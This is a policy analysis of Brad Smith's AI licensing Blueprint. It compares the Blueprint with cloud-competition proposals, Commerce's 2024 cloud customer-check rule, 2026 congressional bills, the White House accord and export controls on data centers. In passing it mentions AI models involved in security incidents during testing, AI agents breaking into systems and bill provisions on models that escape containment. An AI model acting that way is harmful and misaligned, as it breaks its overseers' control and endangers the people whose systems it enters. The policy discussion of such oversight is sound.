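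Ramzanali proposes six policies to deal with both market power and security. One is structural separation, which normally bars a company from owning both an essential service and businesses that compete with its customers. Neutrality rules would require cloud providers to treat customers alike. Portability and interoperability rules would let customers move their data elsewhere or spread their work over several clouds. The other three policies would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, restrict foreign adversaries' ownership of American providers, and require providers to check their customers.

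| Matter | Smith | Ramzanali |
|---|---|---|
| License for AI data centers | Required | Not among the six policies |
| Customer checks | Required in sensitive cases | Required |
| Owning businesses that compete with customers | No limit | Structural separation |
| Equal treatment of customers | No duty | Neutrality rules |
| Moving to another cloud | No duty | Portability and interoperability rules |
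| Foreign adversaries | Help with export controls | Limits on owning or controlling American providers |

Microsoft would keep its whole business under Smith's plan and might gain customers. Ramzanali's plan could force it to choose between running Azure and owning AI products that compete with Azure's customers. Both plans include customer checks, but they are a small part of Ramzanali's, taking up about a page.

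Congress could have combined parts of both plans. In an earlier Vanderbilt paper, Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) listed licensing among the tools of an antimonopoly policy for AI, along with separation, open access and interoperability. Telephone companies, whose licenses Smith took as a model, have long had a duty to carry everyone's calls on fair terms. Smith's proposal left out that duty, and adding it would have been the most direct answer to the charge that he was protecting Microsoft.

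In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that the partnerships Ramzanali wants to restrict are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which cloud companies supply money and computing while developers concentrate on models. OpenAI might have struggled to pay for its supercomputers without Microsoft's investment, which a strict separation rule could have forbidden. The two companies ended Azure's exclusive position without being forced to by law, but only after more than three years, which is a long time in AI. The case for neutrality and portability rules is stronger than the case for breaking up the companies, because such rules would keep the investment that Barnett values and remove much of Birch's reason to turn Dogwood away.

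### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument depends on questions that could be settled by measurement, such as how long an open-weight model from any country takes to match a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed one. If the gap is three years, a license gives everyone else time to prepare, but if it is six months, an American license mostly handicaps American developers. The gap may also differ by ability, since a skill that depends on cheap training data will spread faster than one that needs a huge computer.

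Researchers could also test how much the models help attackers by giving the same task to people with and without access to a model. Guha and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia was an early, informal attempt. Testing Howard's case would require a similar comparison for defenders, which is harder to run because the attacks that well-informed defenders prevent are hard to count.

The burden of a license on a small developer is harder to predict because, although fees and staffing costs are easy to estimate, the delay depends on an agency that does not exist. A government could learn something about the delay from a trial period in which developers apply and the agency times its decisions but cannot block anyone.

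Ramzanali and Barnett disagree about how often cloud companies favor the developers they have invested in. The FTC's example shows it has happened at least once. The companies' own records would show who asked for chips, who got them, how long each customer waited and what it paid.

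## Did Microsoft's support survive a concrete customer-check rule?

On 29 January 2024, eight months after Smith published the Blueprint, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to check their foreign customers. The rule specified details that Smith had mostly left open, including how many days a provider had to report a customer. Microsoft replied on 29 April, the last day for comments. According to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024), the company asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Whether Microsoft was going back on the Blueprint depends on how closely the rule resembled what Smith had asked for.

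### Two executive orders in one rule

Commerce was carrying out two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers. The notice of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that hackers can abandon a server after an attack and quickly rent another. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the concern that foreigners might rent American chips to train a large AI model that helps with hacking.

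A hacker may need one cheap server for a week, while the developer of a large model needs thousands of chips for months. Smith meant his customer checks, part of what he called KY3C, for highly capable AI models, and only Biden's order addressed those.

About eighteen months before Smith proposed customer checks in 2023, Microsoft had argued against one form of them. In autumn 2021, when Commerce asked how to carry out Trump's order, Microsoft and Google Cloud wanted the department to walk back the plan. They argued that their own measures against abuse already met the government's aims, according to Friedman (2021), *Cloud Service Providers Argue for ‘Risk-Based Approach’ To Prevent Abuse*, in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. Microsoft was concerned about relying on cloud companies to verify national identity when the attackers were so sophisticated. The Bureau of Industry and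 Security said the 21 comments it received that year generally supported identity checks, though some commenters predicted that skilled hackers would evade them.

### What a provider would have to do

The rule covered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage, networks or similar basic resources on which customers run software they choose. This includes both a cluster of 30,000 chips and a free trial of a small virtual server. It does not seem to include finished software, because the customer doesn't choose what runs. A foreign company that sent requests to GPT-4 over the internet would therefore probably not have been checked, although Smith had wanted companies to know who was using such models, at least in sensitive cases. But a foreign small business that rented a server for its website would have had to prove its identity, which Smith had never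 suggested.

The full text appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies. Under it, Birch, the imaginary cloud company from the earlier examples, would have to do the following when someone asks for an account:

1. Birch finds out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If they are, the other steps do not apply. The rule defines beneficial owners as the banking rules do.
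2. If any of them is foreign, Birch collects names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the places from which the customer will use the service. It also logs the internet address and time of each login.
3. Birch verifies these identities before it opens the account, using documents or other methods that it chooses.
4. If it cannot verify them, it follows its own written policy on when to refuse, restrict or close an account.
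5. It keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

These steps would make up Birch's written customer identification program. Birch would certify the program to Commerce every year and hand it over within ten days of a request. Commerce could assess Birch's compliance and ask for an audit. A violation could cost $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and anyone who willfully broke the rule could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Blueprint names no inspector and proposes no fines.

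Birch would also have to make its foreign resellers run similar programs. If it knew a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Birch could avoid most of these duties by applying for an exemption. Commerce could exempt a provider with a good program for detecting and stopping abuse, one that looks for warning signs such as odd account activity. With an exemption, Birch would still have to report AI training.

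Suppose Elm, an imaginary Canadian developer, signs a contract to train a large model on Birch's chips for 96 days. If the model meets technical conditions that Commerce had yet to publish, Birch has 15 days to report the deal. Birch must identify Elm and its owners, estimate the number of operations, and give the dates of the run and the type of chip. It must also describe how Elm protects its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the past four years.

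A contract could also become reportable midway if Birch had reason to believe the model would be more capable than planned. An American cloud company's investment in a foreign developer was also reportable if it was made partly in cloud credits and the company had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. A partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI could therefore have fallen under the rule if the developer had been foreign. If Alder, which is American, trained its own model on the same chips, Birch would have nothing to report.

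The report would give officials early notice but little power to act on it. Commerce could ask for more information or open a separate review of the transaction. It could also ban accounts for foreigners who use American clouds for malicious cyber activity, but providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Even if Commerce imposed a ban on the first day of Elm's run, the run would end 12 weeks before Birch had to comply. Smith's license would have been far stricter, because Elm would have needed permission to deploy the model.

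### Smith's proposal, the rule and the objections

Commerce received nearly 500 comments, Friedman writes in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Amazon's cloud business also raised security concerns. Microsoft's request was narrower than its 2021 request. Friedman wrote that the company wanted to cut the required data down to the most promising part, which implies it would accept some collection. The phrase about burdensome requirements does not show which items it would have kept.

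BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies that lists Microsoft among its members, went through the rule clause by clause. It agreed that customer checks could play an important role if they were aimed at the most highly capable models, which is close to Smith's position. It then asked for changes to most of the duties:

| Duty | Smith, May 2023 | Commerce, January 2024 | Trade association, April 2024 |
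|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | Users of highly capable models, at least in sensitive cases | All foreign customers of IaaS | A narrower group, perhaps without low-risk foreign governments |
| When to check | Not stated | Before the account opens | Let customers in while the check continues |
| What to collect | Not settled | Identity, owners, payment details, login records, places of use | Drop the places of use |
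| How long to keep records | Not stated | Two years after the account closes or its last use | At most 90 days |
| Resellers | Whoever deals directly with the customer does the checking | Providers make foreign resellers run checks and drop those that fail | No duty to judge whether a reseller is acting in good faith |
| Large training runs | Somebody reports heavy use of computing, as "one possible approach" | The provider reports foreign runs within 15 days | The customer reports, above a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP |

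Smith had left so much open that few of these requests contradict him directly. The complaint about whom to check is a good one because, as BSA pointed out, Birch cannot tell which customers are foreign until it has looked at all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that Birch has a million customers, of whom five could afford to train a frontier model. If a basic check costs $10, checking everyone costs $10 million. Investigating the five thoroughly, at $50,000 each, costs $250,000. A company could sincerely want the thorough investigations and still oppose checking everyone.

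The complaint about data collection is weaker. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that providers already hold most customers' names, payment details and login addresses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that many providers did. The bureau had also left national identity numbers out of the rule because of earlier complaints about the burden. The main new work would have been verifying identities, especially those of owners, whom a cloud company normally has no reason to look up.

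BSA argued that stored records attract thieves, and that keeping them for two years could cause friction with allies that prefer companies to keep less data. But the 90-day limit would most benefit hackers who plan to stay hidden for months. If a hacker closed an account on 1 March and the victim discovered the break-in in September, Birch could have deleted the hacker's details by the end of May.

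The request about training runs would weaken the main use of such reports under Smith's scheme, which is to find developers who have not applied for a license. If only the customer has to report, a dishonest customer can stay silent and nobody else has to report the run. The problem is worse when the customer is abroad, because American officials can fine Birch much more easily than Elm. BSA was right, though, that a provider often lacks some of the information Commerce wanted. Birch can count Elm's chips, but it would have to ask Elm about past thefts. Commerce could have met that objection by making Birch report what it can measure and Elm report the rest.

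BSA's request for a fixed threshold fits more easily with the Blueprint, since Smith also wanted to start with computing power. The rule's definition gave no numerical threshold and included models that could help with "social engineering attacks" or disinformation, which might describe almost any good language model.

### Objections to customer checks in general

Voci (2024), who wrote the US Chamber of Commerce's comment, went much further than BSA. He wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's order, and to eliminate the identity checks or narrow them significantly. At a minimum, he wanted the checks to cover only customers from countries of concern, or to exempt customers from allied countries and close trading partners.

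Voci also rejected the comparison with banks that Smith had based his proposal on. Banks cooperate through international agreements and follow shared standards, he wrote, while foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identity. A customer who dislikes Birch's questions can rent from a foreign competitor. That is a serious problem for anyone selling small servers, but it was less serious for frontier training in 2024 because few companies anywhere could supply tens of thousands of advanced chips.

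His other main argument was that hackers lie about who they are or use stolen credentials to pass as Americans. A customer who succeeded would escape every later step under the rule. BSA had made much the same argument in 2021. Doubts also came from outside the trade groups. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, described downsides of identity checks in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) and saw potential in the exemption for providers with good abuse programs.

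This argument is much stronger against Trump's order than against Biden's. Somebody who rents one server can use a stolen identity for a week and move on, but it is much harder to keep up a false identity while negotiating for 30,000 chips and using them for three months. The argument also counts against Smith's proposed checks on people who use powerful models, because those users can hide behind a stolen account just as hackers can. Smith could not have adopted his allies' argument in full without giving up part of KY3C.

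The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups that Microsoft helped to found, was concerned mainly about privacy. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that large stores of customer data would attract both hackers and government demands. For example, a foreign newspaper that criticizes its own government would have to tell Birch where its staff log in from, and might be in danger if that record leaked. Smith had not settled who should keep such data, so his proposal would have had the same problem for any such customers it covered.

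The coalition also objected under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars many cloud services from giving the government information about a customer without legal process, such as a subpoena. Birch's report on Elm appears to be that kind of disclosure. SIIA (2024), a comment from another software trade group, adds that an executive order cannot override a statute, and that the requirement to log customers' internet addresses would be illegal without a court order.

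If the objection is correct, Commerce could not have required the training reports even if it had made them cheaper. But Congress could have authorized them, and Smith had asked for licensing by statute. Microsoft could therefore consistently support reporting under a new law and object to this rule.

### Still a proposal

The rule has not taken effect. AGORA lists it as proposed, and as of December 2026, more than two and a half years after the comment period closed, Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it.

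Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The identity checks rest mainly on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect, so Commerce could still try to finish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a separate remote-access rule under export-control law, which does not complete the 2024 proposal.

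Microsoft has therefore never had to carry out the customer checks that Commerce proposed. The draft rule tested its endorsement because it carried real costs, but the company never had to choose between accepting a final rule and fighting one in court.

### Bargaining or retreat

The April 2024 filing may have been ordinary bargaining. Companies that support a law in principle still try to make it cheaper to comply with, and Commerce had asked for comments on nearly every part of the proposal. Alternatively, Microsoft may have supported customer checks when they were an idea in a policy paper and lost interest once they would cost it money.

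Bargaining better explains Microsoft's opposition to the identity checks. The company had objected to them in 2021, before Smith endorsed any customer checks, so its opposition cannot have begun with the costs that Commerce spelled out in 2024. Smith had also limited his proposal to "certain instances", while Commerce wanted to cover every foreign customer. The history is still a little awkward for Smith, because he presented customer checks as a familiar duty that the cloud industry could adopt from banks after Microsoft had already told the government that one version of them was a poor idea.

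The training reports are harder to judge. They were the part of the rule closest to the Blueprint, and BSA wanted to shift them to the customer, which would have removed most of their value for enforcement. But a trade association's comment is often a compromise among its members, so Microsoft may not have shared this position or BSA's favorable view of customer checks.

Microsoft's full comment, filed in Commerce's docket DOC-2021-0007, is the first place to look for better evidence. If Microsoft proposed a workable replacement, such as verifying every customer who rents enough chips to train a frontier model and reporting those customers itself, it was bargaining. If it only listed duties it wanted removed, the second explanation becomes more likely. Its answer on the Stored Communications Act would be especially useful, because a company that wants to report large training runs would ask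 Congress to make the reports legal.

Microsoft's actions after April 2024 may be better evidence of its support than anything it wrote then. If it wanted a narrower rule, it had a reason to press Commerce to finish one, but if it wanted no rule, it could simply wait. Lobbying disclosures and officials' meeting records might show which it did. Microsoft could also have started checking its largest customers without a rule. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so the checks would cost little. If Microsoft did this, it could publish how many customers it investigated and how many it turned away.

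## What happened to licensing in Washington and in Microsoft's own policy

The Commerce Department could draft its customer checks because two presidents had told it to, but creating a licensing agency required an act of Congress. More than three years after the Blueprint, Congress has not passed one. Smith's best opportunity came in September 2023, when a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed their own licensing system and asked him what he thought of it.

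### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May, published their framework a few days before the hearing of 12 September. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they were developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, they would have had to manage risks, test their models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

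Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the body would have its own AI expertise and work with existing agencies. His outline also included watermarks on AI content, access to data for researchers, and liability for companies whose products breach privacy or endanger the public. He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

The senators' framework was broader than the Blueprint because it covered facial-recognition models, which can be small and far from the frontier, but Blumenthal's outline had no license for data centers. Smith accepted the broader coverage, writing that Microsoft "supports this approach" and that it struck a sensible balance. He then asked the senators to add the data center license.

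Microsoft's inclusion of its own data centers is good evidence that it meant its 2023 proposal, since it could have endorsed the senators' framework and taken credit for cooperating without mentioning them. Critics who suspected regulatory capture would answer that a licensed cloud might gain customers, but Microsoft was still asking for a regulator that could shut down its data centers.

Blumenthal asked Smith whether licensing and an oversight body would be enough, and what powers the body should have. Smith answered the first question but named no powers, though his opening statement had called for "real and effective oversight".

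The other witnesses did not agree on what a license should cover. Dally of Nvidia said AI services in high-risk sectors could face licensing "when necessary", but he dismissed the fear of an uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, so he saw much less reason to license the frontier models that worried Smith. Hartzog wanted to go beyond licensing. He asked for companies to have legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data they use, and for bans on practices such as emotion recognition.

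The senators also had different problems in mind. Hawley spent his first round of questions on what Bing Chat did with children's data. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election content, and she and Hawley introduced a bill against it the same day. Licensing frontier models would do little about either problem, and a senator mostly concerned about election fakes could pursue a short bill without creating an agency. That may partly explain why the framework did not become law, although Congress has passed few technology laws of any kind.

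### Promises that needed no law

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft was among the first companies to make voluntary commitments to the White House on frontier AI. The companies promised to attack their own models to find safety risks, share what they learned about threats, protect their systems from intruders and insiders, and develop marks for AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do.

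None of this required government permission. The commitments also covered only models more capable than those already on the market. That left out GPT-4, which Smith had given as his example of a model that should need a license. The commitments therefore covered fewer models than his plan and committed each developer to less.

Smith told the senators in writing that the commitments were a strong foundation but that "we also need laws and regulation" to build on it, so he was not offering the commitments as a substitute for licensing.

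He also suggested that Congress start with a smaller step. It could require companies bidding for federal contracts to attest that they followed standards based on the federal AI Risk Management Framework, starting with AI systems that affect people's rights or their access to essential services. Such a rule would be easy to pass and to obey, since each company would certify itself, but it would not affect developers that did not want federal contracts.

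### An order to report

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

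The order also required anyone who owned or was building a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data center with fast internal links and a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

These duties resembled several that Smith had proposed: advance notice of large training runs, test results for the government, and a way for officials to learn where large computing clusters were. But the order did not require developers to wait for approval, so one that had filed its reports could train and release its model whatever the reports contained.

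The thresholds were also high for 2023. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the amount that triggered a report. The supercomputer in Iowa was even further below the line for hardware. If each of its 10,000 GPUs had a top speed of about 10¹⁴ operations a second, then:

10,000 × 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁸ operations per second

That is a hundredth of the hardware threshold. The order was aimed at the next generation of models and machines, and would not have required a report on either the model or the machine Smith had used to explain why the country needed licenses.

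The two thresholds did not fit together well, either. Suppose Birch, the imaginary cloud company, has a cluster a quarter of the size that the order covered, and runs it at 40 percent of its top speed. The time it needs for 10²⁶ operations is:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2.5 × 10¹⁹) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Alder could rent that cluster and, in under four months, train a model large enough to require reporting, while Birch would not have to report the cluster. If Alder didn't report the model, the hardware rule would not have revealed it. A license for data centers would have closed that gap if the agency had set the size limit low enough to cover the cluster.

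A president can use an existing law to collect information, but Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new one before an agency could forbid a company from releasing software. So Biden had not necessarily rejected licensing just because his order did not require it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its reporting duties after less than fifteen months. The revocation supports Smith's choice to ask for licensing by statute, because a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

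### Silence in 2025

Microsoft last clearly endorsed licensing in 2024, when it supported licenses for compute providers. Smith's last clear request that Congress require licenses for models appears to have been in September 2023. Three Microsoft statements from the first half of 2025 are relevant to whether the company had changed its position.

In February 2025 Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how the company checks its most capable models. Staff look for signs that a model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, or could act with a high degree of autonomy. They rate the risk from low to critical, and senior executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

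Much of this follows the conditions that Smith had listed for the model license. The February framework leaves out the regulator because it is an internal procedure, and a company cannot license itself. It neither endorses nor contradicts licensing. But it is a careful form of self-restraint, and Smith had argued in 2023 that the public should not have to depend on developers' self-restraint.

That same month, the White House asked the public how an AI Action Plan could keep the United States ahead in AI and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Microsoft was among those that replied. Companies had little to gain by proposing a new licensing agency in their replies, so if Microsoft left one out, that would be weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

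On 8 May 2025 Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. His priorities were electricity and permits for data centers, training for workers, and persuading other countries to adopt American AI. Licensing models was not among them, though he did not reverse his support for it. At the same hearing Altman, whose call for licensing Smith had endorsed two years earlier, reversed his position and said that requiring developers to get government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

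Smith may have changed the subject because he no longer wanted licenses, or because he saw no point in asking for them when the president had just revoked a rule that only required reporting and the committee wanted to hear about competition with China. If he was only waiting for a better time, he should have returned to licensing once politicians became worried about AI again.

### Milk, aircraft and frontier models

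Politicians became worried in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing, and the government used export controls against both companies. According to *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026), Smith complained in July that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. A published licensing law would have met that objection.

In October he went much further. In a BBC interview released on the 11th, he said that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI". Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, described the three measures he set out:

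- A safety brake for any AI that controls autonomous devices or critical infrastructure. Both the company running the model and the cloud beneath it should have one.
- A legal duty to write incident reports, so that people learn when an AI agent has broken into their systems.
- Examination of frontier models by government evaluators, who would sign off on a model before its release.

Smith called the last measure the biggest and most important. If a developer may not release a model until the government signs off, the developer needs a license, whatever the law calls it. Smith had described the same requirement to the senators in 2023. This time he raised it partly as a question of whether governments should do this, and sign-off could also mean an opinion that a developer is free to ignore. But his comparison with passenger aircraft suggests the stricter meaning, because a manufacturer cannot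 put a new airliner into service without the inspectors' approval.

His other comparison, with milk, suggests a different kind of control. Dairies in the United States generally need a permit to operate, and inspectors visit them and test samples rather than approve each carton before it is sold. A similar system for AI would be closer to the license for data centers, with continuing checks on the site and not just on each new product.

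Smith did not draw that conclusion in Constantin's account. He still wanted the brake in the cloud, but the three measures did not include a data center license, an idea he had neither withdrawn nor renewed.

Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough. Two days later in Dublin, on the eve of an international AI summit, he called for "real and effective safety standards" that the public could trust, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also urging an emergency brake, according to Leong's *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* (2026).

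The October statements favor the explanation that Smith had been waiting, since he returned to the idea of government approval for frontier models as soon as there was an audience for it. They are much weaker evidence of Microsoft's willingness to have its own data centers licensed, which was the more unusual half of the 2023 proposal and would burden Microsoft the most.

### The accord Microsoft did not sign

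One of the voluntary pledges Smith had in mind was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that asked for four layers of safety controls and set no penalties or timeline. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, circulated the draft. Nadella attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed.

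The deadlines came on 3 December, when the White House published what the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to do. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

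An auditor hired under the accord is a much weaker enforcer than a licensing agency. The company chooses the auditor and can replace it. The auditor can criticize a model but cannot keep it off the market. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though it loses some goodwill at the White House, which may matter a good deal if it sells to the government.

Microsoft's missing signature does not mean that it opposes oversight. Two weeks after the lunch, Smith praised such pledges and asked for binding rules that would go well beyond them. But the December and January deadlines do not apply to Microsoft, although it develops AI models and runs one of the largest clouds in the world.

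Microsoft's absence from the accord could also make the other companies' audits less thorough. OpenAI signed, and Microsoft is its primary cloud provider. An auditor assessing how well OpenAI protects its weights would probably have to look at the security of the data centers that hold them, and for many of those OpenAI would need Microsoft's help. Microsoft may well give it, under its contracts with OpenAI or as a courtesy, but the accord doesn't require it to. The Blueprint would have dealt with this by putting a separate duty on the data center operator.

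### The bills in Congress

Congress was busy with AI in 2026 without passing much. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had found no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Four proposals bear most directly on frontier models, besides Lieu's bill for a kill switch:

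- **The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July as a stand-alone bill, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces to the broader Great American AI Act. The duties grow with the size of the developer. They include published descriptions of each model, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
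- **A Senate draft.** In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- **Anthropic's draft.** Politico published this confidential text on 16 October, after the company had been circulating it to lawmakers. It would require outside evaluations for catastrophic risk, and the government could block a model only through a court.
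- **Blumenthal and Hawley's bill.** Three years after their framework, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A bill they introduced in September 2025 would have made developers take part in a federal testing program before deploying an advanced system, which falls short of requiring them to pass.

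None of these proposals, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would require a license for a data center or a model. The Senate draft comes closest because it would let the government block a release, as a licensing agency can. But under licensing a developer must wait for approval, whereas a power to block stops a release only if officials use it.

If the agency is slow, a license delays the developer, but a power only to block releases could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model. Suppose Alder finishes a model on 1 March and the agency needs four months to examine it. Under a license, Alder has to wait until July. If the agency can only block releases, Alder can release the model on 1 March unless officials already have a case against it. They might find the problem in May and order Alder to withdraw the model, but by then attackers could have used it for two months, and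 if Alder had published the weights, nobody could get them back.

Anthropic's draft would make it even harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives these thresholds. If a model would help criminals steal $3 million from each of 300 companies but nobody would be hurt, Commerce could not block it, because the $900 million in damage would be below the threshold.

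Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or to the outside evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer and its users, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Hashim also reports that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concludes that the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

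Hashim criticizes the draft but says its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic also had a reason to want a judge involved, since Commerce had made it withdraw two models in June. A court hearing with a defined standard would protect developers from such orders, but the draft sets the standard so high that it would also protect them from many reasonable orders. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

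The FRONTIER Act's licensing requirement applies to evaluators. A firm would need a license to audit a frontier developer, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted on social media that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Licensing evaluators is a sensible response to that problem, and it fills a gap in the Blueprint's plan for outside testing. However, the developer would still decide whether to release a model, even if a licensed evaluator had found something alarming.

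Smith's October 2026 request for government sign-off was therefore stricter than most of what Congress was considering, as his 2023 request for licenses had been. His proposed data center license has even less support in Congress. The closest thing to it in American law is the permission exporters need to ship advanced chips to data centers abroad.

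## Export controls as a partial licensing system for data centers

An American company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to Abu Dhabi needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also proposed the 2024 customer checks. The bureau can refuse the license or grant it on conditions, such as who may enter the data center, who may rent the machines and what the operator must report. Between 2024 and 2026 the government set up such conditions for data centers, expanded them, dropped the expansion and wrote a new version, all without a new law from Congress. Microsoft publicly objected to one version and expanded in the Persian Gulf under licenses of this kind.

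### How a chip license reaches a foreign data center

American export law still applies to a chip after it leaves the United States. Sending the chip on to another country is a "reexport", and giving it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country is a "transfer". Either can require a license. The law also covers many chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so being made in Taiwan does not exempt a chip.

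American officials cannot shut down a data center in Malaysia, but the bureau can block exports of the newer chips its owner will want in a few years. This threat works best on an operator that plans to grow. An operator that already has all the chips it needs can break its promises and keep running, whereas under Smith's plan a data center without a license could not host a frontier model.

For years the law also had a large gap, because selling computing over a network did not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided this in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau later tightened the rules on the chips themselves, but companies headquartered in China could still rent the chips from data centers in other countries. Since November 2023, these companies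 have needed a license to receive advanced chips even at a site outside China, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Some companies sell Chinese customers computing from chips located outside China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes one of them, Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that uses chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US officials suspect it of diverting the chips themselves to China, which would be more serious.

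The government eventually narrowed the gap through its control over chip shipments. Renting out computing is still not an export in itself, but shipping a chip to a data center is, and the bureau can require a license for the shipment because of how the data center will use the chip.

### Validated data centers

In October 2024 the bureau offered foreign data centers a way to avoid a separate license for each order of chips. It already had a program for trusted foreign buyers, called validated end users, and its notice in the Federal Register (2024) extended the program to data centers. Joining was voluntary, and an operator that failed to win approval could still apply for ordinary licenses.

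Suppose Birch, the imaginary cloud company, wants approval for a site in the United Arab Emirates.

1. Birch gives the bureau a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it, and discloses any links with organizations on American sanctions lists. It also submits plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access, and explains how much computing each use requires.
2. The Emirati government talks to the Commerce and State Departments and gives assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
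3. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State judge the application together. They may want to visit the site first, and Birch has to agree to later visits.
4. If they approve, the bureau sends Birch a letter that lists the items it may receive and the conditions. For example, Birch might have to keep out anyone who works for a country of concern, and limit how much computing it sells to such countries.
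5. Twice a year, Birch reports which chips it has, when they arrived, how it is using its computing, and what each customer is doing with it.
6. American officials review Birch's records periodically, on site if they choose. The government can suspend or revoke the approval, entirely or in part.

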